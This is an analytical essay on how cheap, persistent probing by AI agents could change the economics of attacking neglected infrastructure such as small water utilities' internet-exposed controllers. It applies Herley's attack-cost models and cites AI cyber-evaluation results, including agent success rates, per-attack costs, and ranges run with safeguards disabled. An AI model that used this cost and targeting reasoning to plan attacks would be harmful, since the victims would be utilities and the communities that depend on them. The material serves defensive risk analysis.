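# How cheap, persistent automated probing changes the economics of defending neglected infrastructure

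## What counts as neglected infrastructure, and what is automated probing?

Neglected infrastructure means connected systems that people depend on but that nobody reliably inventories, updates or watches. Much of it is industrial equipment that stays in service for decades and belongs to small organisations with few or no security staff. Attackers have mostly left it alone because breaking into a system took a skilled person's time and was rarely worth it. That may change with AI agents, which are AI models that plan and carry out many steps using software tools, with little or no human direction. If their attempts are cheap enough, systems that nobody thought worth attacking may become worth trying.

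A small water utility might have a staff of three and a pump station several miles out of town. An industrial controller, a small computer often called a PLC, reads the level in the tank and switches the pump on and off. American University's *How Hackers Attack Municipal Water Systems and Why Utilities Are So Vulnerable* compares it to a household thermostat, which does much the same job for a boiler. To save staff from driving out at night, a contractor fits a mobile modem so that an operator can check the tank from home. The contractor can also use it to diagnose faults without a site visit. After the contractor leaves, nobody adds the modem to the utility's equipment list.

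If the modem links the controller straight to the internet, the controller is an exposed system, meaning that anyone on the internet can reach it. To break in, an outsider also needs a flaw, an error in the software or its set-up that lets them do what they should not. The usual remedy for a software flaw is a patch, an update from the maker that removes it. A patch will not fix a set-up flaw, such as a factory password that the contractor left in place.

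Makers eventually stop patching old equipment. *Malicious Cyber Actors Targeting Water and Wastewater Sector Internet-Facing Programmable Logic Controllers* (2026), a warning from the FBI and the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA), defines an end-of-life device as one that the maker no longer sells or actively supports, so it gets no further security updates. A joint fact sheet from the FBI, the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), and CISA's British counterpart, the NCSC, uses a slightly fuller test, calling a device "unsupported" when the maker has stopped both issuing patches and monitoring the product for defects. The end of monitoring matters because a flaw can then remain in the device without appearing in any catalogue.

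The modem in this example is realistic. CISA (2026) warned in July that mobile modems fitted by operators, vendors or outside installers may be missing from a utility's records and routine security scans, even at utilities with mature security. Attackers targeted more than 100 exposed US water systems that month, most often controllers wired directly to such a modem, according to SecureWorld's *Over 100 U.S. Water Utilities Targeted in July Alone, CISA Confirms*. Censys (2026), a company that continuously maps the internet, finds roughly 70% of exposed industrial systems worldwide on consumer and mobile networks, a share that has barely changed in two and a half years. An address on a mobile network usually leads back to the phone company, so someone who finds the pump and wants to warn its owner may not know which town it is in.

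Age alone does not make a system neglected. A thirty-year-old controller, for example, is not neglected if it sits behind a secure gateway (a checkpoint that verifies who is connecting before it passes anything on) and staff review the connections. A forgotten webcam in an empty office is neglected, but it is not infrastructure because nobody depends on it. Neglect describes the system more than its owner. CISA's warning about undocumented modems implies that a well-run utility can have one neglected pump.

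### Why systems fall into neglect

Sometimes the owner does not know that the system is reachable. Electrical Contractor's *Hackers Target Water Infrastructure* quotes an advisory in which US agencies cautioned that owners who rely on outside service providers "may not realize that their systems are exposed". *42% of security flaws found across US water equipment have no fix* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that contractors may have connected most of the exposed US water controllers without the utilities noticing. Joshua Corman, who leads a project on the resilience of water utilities, told a congressional subcommittee that many new systems also arrive connected by default, and that some do not work at all without an internet connection (Corman (2026), in *Research-Driven Resilience*). None of these sources gives a firm count of unaware owners, which would be hard to get because owners cannot report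 a connection they do not know about in a survey.

A contractor can also make the same mistake for many customers. The FBI and EPA noted that several of the utilities attacked in July had similar network set-ups from third parties, which may have let attackers reuse a successful attack on one utility against others. A mistake that looks local may therefore exist in many towns without their knowing it.

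Other owners know their systems are neglected but cannot afford to fix them. The United States has about 53,000 community water systems (those that serve the same people year-round), and most run their computers and control equipment independently. Corman contrasts them with hospitals, which often belong to chains that share management and technology. Regulators hold water rates down, capital spending is slow, and 57% of operators expect to retire within ten years. Only about 420 of the 53,000 systems, under 1%, belong to the sector's information-sharing centre. Membership is a crude measure of security, since members may do nothing with it and non-members may still be well defended, but a figure that low suggests that most small utilities have no time to work on security.

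Corman's rule is "If you can't afford to protect it, then you can't afford to connect it." This is sound advice, but a utility sees the savings in fuel and overtime from a remote connection immediately, while it has to pay for protection every year and may never bear the cost of an attack.

Some systems cannot be patched, even though the owner knows about them and would pay to fix them. Udinmwen reports that 42% of the flaws found across US water equipment have no fix. That is a share of flaws, not devices, so a few old products with many flaws could account for much of it. It also does not show how many of the affected devices can be reached from outside. In other cases a patch exists, but utilities may put off installing it to avoid interrupting operations, as American University's account notes. A town cannot go without water while someone restarts a controller and checks whether it still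 works.

A patch can also fail to reach the equipment that needs it. Industrial products often contain shared, freely available software written by others. Corman points out that these dependencies are poorly understood, so the software's maintainers may fix a flaw but the controller that contains it may never get the fix.

In practice the causes overlap. CISA's *Remediate Vulnerabilities for Internet-Accessible Systems*, an older guidance document, attributes most end-of-life systems still in service to budget constraints, so a controller with no patch is often one that a richer owner would have replaced. Distinguishing the causes is still useful because the remedies differ. A phone call may be enough for the utility that did not know about its modem, but it does little for one that knows and has no money. If the maker never wrote a patch, neither a call nor a grant will produce one, though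 money might pay for a replacement or a gateway in front of the old device.

### Scanning and probing

Scanning means sending requests to many internet addresses to see what responds, without adapting to the replies. It used to be slow. A 2008 census of the visible internet took three months, as the computer scientist Zakir Durumeric said in a talk (Durumeric), and a 2010 survey of secure websites also took three months, using three machines.

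Durumeric, Wustrow and Halderman (2013), of the University of Michigan, released a free scanner that could cover the public internet in under 45 minutes, counting only the roughly four billion addresses of its original numbering scheme. They ran it on one mid-range machine over an ordinary office connection and estimated that a single pass found about 98% of the machines listening at that moment. It was about 1,300 times faster than the general-purpose scanner researchers had used before.

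In January 2013 a researcher outside the Michigan group disclosed flaws in software that thousands of consumer and office products shared. Many of the patches were already out. Two weeks later the Michigan group scanned for affected devices and in under two hours found about 3.4 million that were still vulnerable. The group noted that an attacker could have infected all of them in about the same time. In another test they looked for the entry points of an anonymity network, whose operators deliberately keep the addresses unpublished, and found between 79% and 86% of them. Many developers had assumed that the internet was too large for anyone to search from end to end, and had in effect relied on that to keep services hidden.

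Today an attacker does not need to run the scan. EPA and CISA (2024) reported that they often find the exposed control screens of water systems through publicly available search platforms, which anyone can use. So for more than a decade, obscurity has not stopped anyone from finding out that something responds at the address of the pump station outside town.

A scan doesn't show whether a system has a way in or what the system does. Probing means testing a particular system to find out, and adapting the tests to its responses. (Network engineers use the word more loosely, and the Michigan group call each message their scanner sends a probe.) Until recently, probing needed a person. Suppose a scan returns 100,000 systems that look interesting, and a skilled person needs an hour with each to decide whether it is worth pursuing. At 2,000 working hours a year, that is fifty years of work. The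 numbers are illustrative, but the bottleneck was the skilled person's time, since the scan itself took only an afternoon.

The 3.4 million devices of 2013 were an exception to this because their flaws were so uniform that an attacker did not need to study any one device. Attackers have been able to exploit uniform flaws on exposed systems in bulk since fast scanning arrived, and AI agents change little there. The scarcity of skilled attention helped protect systems whose weaknesses were particular to them, such as an unusual product, a local workaround or a modem that one contractor set up in an odd way. Neglected industrial systems often fit that description because each utility chose its own equipment over several decades, though they fit it less well where one contractor served the whole county.

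### What an AI agent adds

Automation came to hacking long before AI. *Cybersecurity and the Gap Between Skill and Ability*, by the security technologist Bruce Schneier, describes how the ability to do damage slowly separated from skill. In 1998, when a group of hackers told a US Senate committee that they could take down the internet in half an hour, doing damage required skill. Then people who understood very little began to use attack tools that others had written, and the number of possible attackers grew. Schneier argues that AI widens the gap between skill and ability further because the user no longer needs to direct the attack in any detail.

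A ready-made tool fails and moves on when it meets equipment its author didn't anticipate, which has given odd old systems real, if accidental, protection. An agent might keep going, because it can read the documentation for a product it has no specific preparation for, even a scanned manual from the 1990s or one in another language, and work out what the product is for. It can also use an unexpected reply to choose its next step. The National Academies' *Implications of AI for Cybersecurity* (2026), a rapid review by US experts, similarly describes agentic systems as carrying out multi-step tasks, using outside tools and adapting to changing conditions.

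Persistent probing returns to the same systems repeatedly, so it can catch mistakes that are brief or made after the first visit. Suppose a technician bypasses the gateway during a repair and forgets to restore it for three days. An attacker who looks on one random day of the year has a 3 in 365 chance of seeing the gap, which is under 1%. One who looks once a week has a 3 in 7 chance, about 43%, and one who looks every day will see it. Repeat visits take no intelligence, and scheduled scans have been able to make them since 2013. But a scan would record only that something new answers at that address, and a person would still have to notice the change and decide what it meant. An agent can make that judgement on each visit.

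It is less certain whether agents can do all this well against old industrial equipment. The National Academies expect AI to lower the cost and expertise that sophisticated operations require, and say that autonomous agents may probe large attack surfaces (everything an outsider can reach and try to misuse). They add that no widely accepted framework exists for measuring what AI can do in this field. An agent may also read a pump's manual correctly without knowing whether the pump still matches it after twenty years of local repairs.

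If skilled attention stops being scarce, we need to know which neglected systems lose the protection that scarcity gave them, whether their defenders can use the same automation in time, and who pays when the owner cannot. Much depends on how far the cost of probing falls. Cheaper probing is not necessarily nearly free, so the stronger claim has to be tested. The price of one attempt is only part of the cost. If an attempt costs a dollar and works once in a thousand tries, each success costs a thousand dollars on average, and the attacker still has to find a use for access to a small town's pump.

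## Why were most weak systems left alone?

The Microsoft researcher Cormac Herley opened his 2010 paper, *The Plight of the Targeted Attacker in a World of Scale*, by asking why so few internet users seemed to come to harm. Close to two billion people were online and neglecting even basic security measures, yet only a small fraction seemed to be harmed each year. If one weak point is enough to let an attacker in, the number should have been far higher. Over several years, Herley and a colleague, Dinei Florêncio, developed the explanation that most of the attacks that would have worked were not worth anyone's time. They wrote about bank customers and email users, but the argument applies to any weak system that someone might attack for money, including a pump station.

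In *Security, Cyber-crime and Scale*, Herley pointed out that not every user can have a dedicated attacker who keeps trying until something works, which is the scenario security textbooks often start with. Even two million attackers, about a third of the number of software developers at the time, would each face a thousand users. They have to choose their targets, and those who want money choose profitable ones.

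### The attacker's accounts

An attacker who wants money has to choose a target, get in, and turn the access into cash. Herley's condition for the whole business is

E{G} > C

where G is the gain from one attempt, E{G} is the average gain over all attempts, failures included, and C is the average cost of an attempt. C has to cover all three jobs. An attack that brings in $10,000 but works once in a thousand tries has an average gain of $10, so it loses money if each try costs $11.

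Many attacks that look easy are unprofitable when averaged over many targets. *Where Do All the Attacks Go?* (2011) gives the example of using the name of a customer's dog to get into a bank account. This may occasionally work, but learning the names of a million customers' dogs would cost far more than the information is worth.

How the total cost grows with the number of targets, N, also matters. In a scalable attack, doubling the number of targets adds very little to the cost, which Herley writes as C(2N) ≪ 2C(N). Fraudulent mass email and self-spreading viruses are scalable. In a non-scalable attack, someone has to work on each target, so doubling the number of targets doubles the cost. Most types of attack are non-scalable, because a single step that needs effort for each target is enough to make the whole attack non-scalable.

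An attacker who works on each target individually reaches far fewer people than one who sends spam. *Plight of the Targeted Attacker*, Roitzsch's (2010) slides on Herley's paper, uses a documented spam campaign that sent 350 million emails and earned $2,800. If the campaign only broke even, it also cost $2,800. An attacker who spent the same sum on an hour's work per target, at the minimum wage, would reach 386 people. To break even, that attacker would need to earn about 900,000 times as much from the average target as the spammer does.

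Anyone working by hand therefore needs targets whose unusually high value is visible beforehand. Threatpost's *The Economics of Targeted Attacks* (2010) quotes Herley as saying that with scalable attacks "you attack everyone as often as possible", while non-scalable attacks have to be selective because each one takes effort. A pump station is worth a great deal to its town, but a selective thief is unlikely to choose it because it is an unfamiliar machine with no obvious way to make money from it.

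Carlini, Nasr and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs unlock new paths to monetizing exploits*, use a similar model to explain why attackers rarely bothered with products that few people use. (LLMs, or large language models, are the kind of AI model that agents run on.) The value of an attack is the profit per victim times the number of victims, minus the cost of finding the flaw and building the attack. A product with 10,000 users is probably cheaper to break than one with 10 million, but it isn't a thousand times cheaper. When this work takes skilled people's time, an attacker will nearly always prefer the popular product, even though its maker defends it better. This gives an uncommon industrial controller some protection, however badly its owner maintains it.

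Attacks by AI agents are non-scalable by Herley's definition, because each target needs its own run and its own computing, so doubling the number of targets still roughly doubles the cost. But his argument that non-scalable attacks must be selective assumes that each target is expensive to attack, which may not be true for an agent.

### Picking targets

To work out how selective an attacker has to be, suppose that a share d of N systems are viable targets, meaning that an attack would succeed and repay its cost. The attacker cannot directly see which systems are viable, but may be able to guess from signs such as the type of organisation or the age of the equipment. Let tp be the share of viable targets that the attacker picks (the true-positive rate) and fp the share of non-viable systems that the attacker picks (the false-positive rate).

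The attacker then hits d·tp·N viable targets and wastes (1 − d)·fp·N attempts. If a share T of all attempts must pay for the campaign to break even, then

d·tp / (d·tp + (1 − d)·fp) ≥ T

When d and T are both small, nearly all attempts are wasted ones and 1 − d is close to 1, so the left-hand side is close to d·tp/fp. That gives Herley's selection condition:

tp/fp ≥ T/d

An example with invented figures shows how demanding this can be. Suppose a success brings in $10,000, an attempt costs $1,000 of a skilled person's time, and one system in a thousand is viable, so d is 0.001. One attempt in ten must succeed for the attacker to break even, which makes T 0.1 and T/d 100. The attacker must therefore be about 100 times as likely to select any given viable system as any given non-viable one (111 times without the approximation). Herley compares this with medical decisions, where doctors had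 decades of effort and millions of cases to learn from. A mammogram is about 14.5 times as likely to flag a woman who has cancer as one who does not, and the equivalent figure for decisions to remove an appendix is about 7.8.

An attacker can usually get a high share of attempts to pay off by attacking only the surest prospects, but this misses most of the viable targets. In one of Herley's examples, one target in 100,000 is viable and one attempt in ten must pay off. With a fairly good way of telling viable targets from the rest, the attacker can go after fewer than 1% of the viable ones.

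A tenfold fall in the density of viable targets usually cuts an attacker's return by more than tenfold, according to *Security, Cybercrime, and Scale*, the published version of Herley's paper. In *Why do Nigerian Scammers Say They are from Nigeria?*, Herley works through a case in which a successful attack gains nine times what a failed one costs. If one user in ten is viable, an attacker following the most profitable strategy attacks 82% of the viable users. If one in a hundred is viable, the attacker attacks 34% of them, and the number of successful attacks falls by a factor of almost 24.

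Variety has the same effect. Herley takes the second case and divides the viable targets into 20 kinds, each needing a different attack. The share attacked drops from 34% to about 2%, although every target is as weak as before. This gives a formal reason why odd old equipment has been accidentally protected. To an attacker, thousands of water systems with different controllers are many small opportunities. If an agent can work out how to attack each unfamiliar product it encounters, they may become one large opportunity again. Herley's model treats the number of kinds as fixed, so it cannot be used to predict how far this would go.

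Two further problems kept attackers cautious. They could learn what a viable target looks like only by finding some, which is hard when viable targets are rare. They could also run out of money before an attack succeeded. In Herley's example, an attack costs $20 and pays off about once in a thousand tries. It may be very profitable in the long run, but an attacker who starts with $10,000 has about a 60% chance of spending it all without a single success.

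If the cost of an attempt in the invented example falls from $1,000 to $10, only one attempt in a thousand must pay off, so T is 0.001 and T/d is 1. An attacker who picks targets at random then breaks even, and at any cost below $10 it pays to try every system. Attackers no longer need to choose their targets, so a system is no longer protected by showing nothing that would attract a thief. Learning also becomes easier, because $10,000 now buys a thousand attempts instead of ten, and an attacker can learn from each failure for only $10.

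This assumes that the $10 attempt is as likely to succeed as the $1,000 one. If the agent can break into only a tenth of the systems that a skilled person could, d falls to 0.0001 and the required ratio goes back up to 10. We would also need to measure what real attempts cost to know whether $10 is realistic.

### Turning access into money

Breaking into a system is often easier than profiting from it. Florêncio and Herley (2011), in *Is Everything We Know About Password-Stealing Wrong?*, looked at what happens after a thief steals an American's bank password. US rules make banks refund customers for almost all such fraud. If a password were enough to make an irreversible, untraceable transfer, any customer could send money to a hidden account, report a theft and collect a refund. Banks therefore have to keep transfers made with only a password reversible.

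To keep the stolen money, the thief needs a "mule", someone who accepts a reversible transfer and forwards the money through an irreversible one. Mules often believe they are doing a real job. Suppose the thief moves $9,000 to a mule, who keeps $900 as commission and forwards $8,100. When the bank discovers the fraud, it takes back the $9,000. The customer has lost nothing, the thief has $8,100, and the mule owes $8,100.

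Most money mules can be used for only one transfer, and recruiting them takes work. One network of infected computers collected 8,310 banking passwords in ten days. At that rate it would collect about 303,000 a year, and using them all would require roughly as many mules. Florêncio and Herley cite an estimate by Cisco, the network equipment company, that stolen credentials may exceed mule capacity by as much as 10,000 to 1. Asking prices on criminal markets also suggest that stolen accounts are hard to empty, since sellers offered access to accounts said to hold $10 million for $500. These were only advertisements, though, and Florêncio and Herley knew of no published report of an observed sale. They also limited their conclusions to US consumer bank accounts.

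Suppose that an attempt in the invented example still costs $10, but each success also needs $9,500 of human work to collect the $10,000. The attacker keeps $500 per success, so one attempt in fifty must succeed to break even, and T becomes 0.02. Cheap attempts had lowered the required ratio from 100 to just 1, but the cost of collecting the money raises it to 20, which is higher than mammography achieves. If collecting took $10,000 of work or more, the attack would lose money even if attempts were free. So obscurity protects a system much less once attempts are cheap, but the cost of monetisation still protects it.

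How much this protects a water utility depends on what an attacker could sell or threaten. Ransomware, which locks the victim's files and demands payment, doesn't need mules to empty a bank account because the victim sends the money. Herley listed it as one possible strategy that worked best on people without good backups. By 2025, Carlini and colleagues described it as a popular choice with a well-developed market of supporting tools. A utility that cannot bill its customers or run its pumps has a reason to pay, though a small one may have little money.

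Even ransomware can earn little. The WannaCry attack of 2017 hit hundreds of thousands of computers and caused more than $4 billion in losses, but its victims paid only about $250,000, according to *Uplifted Attackers, Human Defenders* (Murphy and Stone, 2025). That is about a dollar per machine. The losses were some 16,000 times what the attackers took, so an attack can make little money and still be disastrous for its victims. The US government attributed WannaCry to North Korea, and the motive remains unclear.

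AI could also lower the cost of collecting. Carlini and colleagues argue that criminals have relied on generic demands because tailoring an attack to each victim took too much human work, and that a language model could do the tailoring. *To Defend Against Cyber Attacks, We Must Teach AI Agents to Hack* (2026) makes the same case for agents, which could look through a victim's files and decide what is worth most. If agents cut the cost of human work in the example from $9,500 to $5,000 per success, the required ratio drops from 20 to 2. Both papers, however, focus on computers full of documents and messages, so their argument applies better to the utility's office network than to its pump controller, which holds nothing anyone would pay to keep private.

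Hughes, Collier and Thomas (2026), in *Stand-Alone Complex or Vibercrime?*, drew on a collection of more than 100 million posts from underground forums and chat channels, and found that AI had so far disrupted established criminal business models very little. They regard dull work such as administration, cashing out and managing customers as a key barrier to growth for many criminal businesses. They also note that legitimate companies are spending heavily to automate this kind of work. Criminals could therefore make monetisation cheaper by adopting ordinary business software.

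### When neglect was nearly rational

If attackers seldom found it worthwhile to come, owners had little reason to prepare for them. Murphy and Stone build on this in their argument about what they call "trailing-edge organisations", which have old software, few security staff and slow patching. In a UK government survey they cite, only 32% of businesses had a policy of installing security updates within two weeks, and only 19% had given any staff security training in the past year. Murphy and Stone take such figures as a sign that managers expect either no attack or one that costs them little. They think managers underestimate the damage, much of which falls on customers and the public. But they accept that managers who expected no attack have mostly been right.

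Most weak systems were left alone for three reasons. Attacks needed people at many stages, few people had the training (and many of those could earn a comfortable living in legitimate software jobs), and the police sometimes caught those who tried. Most badly defended organisations could therefore rely on not being noticed.

In March 2017, staff at the credit agency Equifax heard about a serious flaw in widely used software. They patched their systems within days but missed one old application. Attackers got in through it in May and took records on about 148 million Americans. Equifax didn't notice for 76 days. Murphy and Stone suggest that with less motivated attackers, the application might have gone unnoticed until someone replaced it during routine maintenance. Many neglected systems have presumably been replaced before any attacker noticed them.

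Murphy and Stone expect AI to end this situation in three ways. First, an attacker who can hand control to an AI system no longer has to spend hours on each target. Second, more people can become attackers, because those without technical training can now get step-by-step help and may soon be able to leave all the work to the system. Third, attackers become harder to identify. Investigators often rely on reused code, habits and working hours, and an agent that writes new code around the clock leaves fewer such clues. Attackers who are less afraid of being identified will take more chances.

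In Herley's terms, all three forces lower the attacker's cost, and none raises the gain, G. Delegation reduces the labour in each attempt, new entrants' time is worth less, and weaker attribution reduces the expected punishment, which is also a cost. Murphy and Stone's argument is therefore strongest for organisations that could always have paid a ransom but were too much trouble to find and study. It is weaker for systems from which nobody can extract money, at least when the attacker wants money.

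*Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (2025) offers some support for the second force. In its risk models, AI generally increases the number of attacks, partly by encouraging people who would not have tried before, but decreases it in one case, advanced espionage. These are modelled estimates, not counts of real attacks.

Herley's work contains several objections to this kind of prediction, though he was not writing about AI. He insists that the cost of an attack is never zero. If it were, attackers would hit every target continuously, and there would be far more spam than there is. Attackers have to pay for set-up and infrastructure, and a script that finds dozens of victims today may not find dozens more tomorrow. All of this is true, but Murphy and Stone's prediction only requires the cost to fall below the average gain from an untargeted attempt, which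 was $10 in the example. Running out of victims is also less of a concern with persistent probing, because new mistakes keep appearing in old systems.

A second objection is that an attacker who tries millions of systems will alert defenders, who then put more effort into stopping the attack. But the owners of neglected systems are unlikely to notice. Security companies and government agencies may well notice, and a manufacturer may issue a patch, but none of that helps protect a pump whose owner does not know it is online.

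Mass attacks also attract competitors. Herley and Florêncio (2008), in *A Profitless Endeavor*, compare email fraud to fishing in open waters. Let E now stand for the total effort of all the fraudsters and H(E) for their total take. The take rises with effort at first, then peaks and falls as they exhaust the pool of people they can cheat. If an hour of effort costs each fraudster a, mostly in wages given up elsewhere, newcomers keep arriving until

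H(E) = a·E

At that point the average fraudster earns no more than in another job. Herley told Dark Reading, in *Phishing A Low-Paying, Low-Skills Job*, that "low-skill jobs pay like low-skill jobs". Automation reduces a, which draws in still more effort and, if the peak has already passed, lowers the total take.

A falling total take is bad for fraudsters, but it is much less reassuring for a water utility. The take falls only because the number of attempts has risen, and an attempt that earns the attacker nothing can still harm a utility. The decline also begins only after the number of attempts passes the level at which the total take peaks. Herley and Florêncio thought email fraud had passed that level because so many people were already committing it. Attackers have barely touched most neglected systems, so in the same model, making attacks easier would first increase both the number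 of attacks and the total take. Competition would limit profits only later.

Murphy and Stone also consider the objection that attackers may have held back on purpose, for fear of doing so much damage that a government would have to respond. They reply that restraint is harder to coordinate among more attackers, and that attackers cannot predict the damage anyway. The alleged attackers of Colonial Pipeline, a US fuel company, said in 2021 that they had not meant to cause widespread shortages. Murphy and Stone's argument is persuasive about joint restraint, but each attacker can also hold back independently for fear of arrest. Whether that fear fades depends on the third force. The loss of attribution may be temporary, since Murphy and Stone expect investigators to develop new methods eventually.

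### Attackers who do not need a profit

The profit condition applies to attackers who want money. Herley separates them from attackers with other aims, who have often succeeded as soon as they get in. A saboteur who wants to stop a pump does not have to sell anything afterwards, so the $9,500 of collection work in the example disappears, along with the protection it gave. The gain is no longer money either. A state that wants to be able to disrupt a rival's water supply in a crisis may value access to a pump at more than any criminal could earn from it.

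States left most small systems alone too, but their limits were skill and time. A hypothetical unit of 100 skilled operators, each able to handle ten targets a year, could work on 1,000 targets and would probably choose ministries, power grids and arms makers. That would leave no room for a village pump, even though the pump would be easy to break into and the unit does not care about profit. If agents took over the routine work and each operator could supervise 100 targets, the unit could work on 10,000. It could then include many small water systems without giving up any target it wanted more.

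Carlini and colleagues leave states out of their analysis, arguing that states already have all the resources they need and that the models of early 2025 were therefore unlikely to help them much. This is reasonable for a difficult attack on one important target, where a state would assign its best people anyway. It leaves open whether models would help states attack the thousands of minor targets that those people never had time for.

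The difference between profit-seeking attackers and states also limits what we can learn from past attacks. *Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability, From Model Risk to Systemic Risk* (2026) considers attacks on AI systems that many financial firms share. A profit-seeker tends to spread its efforts over soft targets at the edges, while a state preparing for disruption is almost indifferent to cost. Cost therefore reduces ordinary attacks on the shared systems but does little to prevent the rare, severe ones. Most past incidents were criminal and were absorbed without lasting harm, so they are a poor guide to the severe cases.

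A bank's shared systems take more effort to attack than a neglected pump, but the point about evidence applies to both. Twenty years without an attack on a small utility are fairly good evidence that criminals saw no money in it. They are much weaker evidence that states had no interest, because a state may have been interested all along but had no operator to spare. States have reasons for restraint, including the risk of retaliation, but those reasons weaken if the victim cannot tell who was responsible.

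## What does an AI agent's attempt cost?

In published tests, the computing for a successful attack by an AI agent has cost from under a dollar, for a simple website flaw, to more than $500, for an industrial controller. These amounts are small compared with a skilled person's wages, but an attacker who tries thousands of systems also pays for the failed attempts. The figures also cover almost nothing except computing.

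### Ten websites with known flaws

The lowest prices come from Wiz Research and Irregular's *Testing AI Agents on Web Security Challenges*. Both firms sell security, so they gain when customers worry about AI attacks. They built ten practice websites, each with a flaw modelled on a real incident at a company such as an airline or a bank. A professional tester first solved all ten to confirm that they were fair. Three AI models from mid to late 2025 (Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro) then had to find each flaw and use it to retrieve hidden text as proof that the attack had worked.

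All three models solved the same nine challenges. Including failed runs, a success cost under $1 on six of them and between $1 and $10 on the other three, where the agents succeeded in 30% to 60% of runs at around $2 a run. The study lists bounties, the rewards companies pay people who report flaws, of $2,000 to $27,500 for seven of the nine. A criminal might earn more or less from these flaws, but companies evidently thought they were serious.

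The agents did worse when they had to choose where to look. In a second test, they received only the domain that hosted all the challenges. They solved fewer of them, and each success cost 2 to 2.5 times as much. They moved from site to site and rarely followed a promising lead in depth, whereas the human tester concentrated on whatever looked interesting.

This is the study's most important result for mass probing, because an attacker's agent working through a long list of addresses is never told which systems have a flaw, or whether any do. Even the second test was easier than real mass probing, since every site on the domain had a flaw to find.

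Suppose instead that one system in a hundred has a flaw the agent could find, and that the agent finds it in 30% of runs at $2 a run. A hundred runs cost $200 and produce 0.3 successes on average, so each success costs about $667. If every system had such a flaw, as in the tests, each success would cost less than $7 at the same price per run.

Wiz Research and Irregular also describe a real investigation in which an agent failed. After a customer's system raised an alarm, investigators gave an agent a few starting points and asked it to find out how the intruder had got in. It worked for about an hour, took some 500 actions and found nothing, because it kept trying variations on the starting points. A human investigator searched more widely and found in about five minutes that the intruder had got in through an exposed administration page that still had its factory password, the kind of mistake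 one would expect in neglected infrastructure.

The study's prices exclude the cost of developing the agent, adapting it to a target and paying anyone who supervises it. The models are also more than a year old, and newer ones may be better at choosing where to look.

### Trying again

A cheap attempt that usually fails can still be useful if the attacker can repeat it. With a 30% chance per run, the chance that at least one of five independent runs succeeds is

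1 − 0.7⁵ ≈ 0.83

or 83%, for about $10. Wiz Research and Irregular use similar reasoning to count their three less reliable challenges as solved. They add that so few repeats are unlikely to set off an alarm.

This is correct for a single website on which the agent really does have a 30% chance each time. It is too optimistic when 30% is an average over many different systems, because an agent that fails on a system often fails again for the same reason. Three sets of systems with the same average show how much this matters:

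| How the 30% average arises | Success after one run | Success after five runs |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Every system has a 30% chance | 30% | 83% |
| Half have a 60% chance, half have none | 30% | 49% |
| Three in ten always fall, the rest never do | 30% | 30% |

So 83% is an upper limit. For example, solving the tenth challenge required a clue from a public source outside the website, and no agent looked there in any run. Switching models would not have helped either, since all three failed that challenge.

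Repeating attempts also raises the cost per success when most systems contain nothing to find. In the example where one system in a hundred contains something, allowing up to five runs on each raises that cost from $667 to about $1,200, because each failed run makes it less likely that the system contains anything to find.

Persistent probing partly avoids this by catching new mistakes, but each run adds to the cost. One $2 run a week costs $104 a year for each system, or about $5.5 million for all 53,000 community water systems in the United States. This is only a rough guide, since many of them may expose nothing. A state could easily afford that. A criminal who made $10,000 from each success would need about 550 successes a year, or roughly one utility in a hundred, just to cover the computing.

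### Whole networks

A website is usually one system, but a serious attack may have to cross a whole network. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body, tests how well advanced models can do this on simulated networks called cyber ranges.

In April 2026, AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* reported that Mythos Preview was the first model to complete a simulated 32-step attack on a small, weakly defended company, which would take a human expert about 20 hours. Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model then available only to selected organisations, finished the attack in 3 of 10 attempts and completed 22 steps on average. The next best model averaged 16. On separate short tasks of expert difficulty, which no model could do before April 2025, Mythos Preview succeeded 73% of the time. The simulated attack started from inside the network, with no active defenders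 and no penalty for setting off alerts.

AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* reports prices for runs on this range. Companies charge for models by the token, a fragment of text, and AISI allowed each run up to 100 million tokens. A run of that length cost about $85 with Claude Opus 4.5 or 4.6. With open-weight models, which anyone can download and run on their own machines, it cost an estimated $46 for GLM-5.2 and $1.19 for DeepSeek V4-Pro.

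The $1.19 run was worse value than its price suggests, because V4-Pro made less progress than Claude Sonnet 4.5, a cheaper Claude model released seven months earlier. V4-Pro did better on short tasks. On the short tasks that V4-Pro and Opus 4.5 both solved every time, V4-Pro cost $0.28 per task and Opus 4.5 cost $12.50, about 45 times as much. These figures are based on advertised prices, and AISI ran the open-weight models through other providers, so the real costs may differ.

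By December the agents were beating a much better defended range, which AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) describes. It took five months to build and had no deliberately planted way in. GPT-6.2 Astra solved it in all 12 of its runs and GPT-6 Astra in all 11 that finished, while the older GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time, according to *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026). The median run cost $168 and took 15.4 hours with GPT-6.2 Astra, against $429 and 42.6 hours with GPT-6 Astra. The fastest run took just over five hours and cost about $50. AISI's chief executive wrote that the institute had expected the range to remain unsolved for much longer.

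*AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (Zorz, 2026) lists what made the test easier than a real attack. AISI had switched off the models' safeguards, which normally block requests for help with hacking. The network had automated protection software but no security team to respond to an intrusion. A set-up error also let the models reach internal systems without breaking into the outer ones.

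The missing security team would be a serious omission in a test meant to represent a bank, but it matters less for a small water utility, which has no security team either. Unlike a utility, though, the range had no old equipment. AISI's results do not show whether decades of old equipment would make a network easier for an agent to break into or harder for it to navigate.

At $168 per attempt, an attacker would still have to be selective. In the earlier example, where one system in a thousand is viable and a success brings in $10,000, the attacker would have to be about 17 times as likely to pick a viable system as a non-viable one to break even. That is slightly better than a mammogram does at distinguishing people with breast cancer from those without it. A neglected network should take less work to attack than this hardened one, so its attackers could be less selective.

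The model is only part of what an attacker has to buy or build. For *The Offensive Frontier* (2026), the consulting firm Booz Allen tested 18 AI models on carrying out a complete attack against a real network. Constantin (2026), in *Booz Allen ranked 18 AI models on hacking*, reported that only Claude Mythos finished, but that adding inexpensive software around the other models then closed the gap. Booz Allen sells cyber services and used the results to urge the US government to speed up work on both attack and defence. Still, if inexpensive software can make up for a weaker model, tests of models with only basic software will overstate the minimum cost of an attack.

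### Finding a flaw and exploiting it

An agent facing an unfamiliar product may have to find a flaw and then work out how to exploit it. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026), a review by a research group that tracks AI progress, found much clearer evidence of improvement in exploiting flaws than in finding them.

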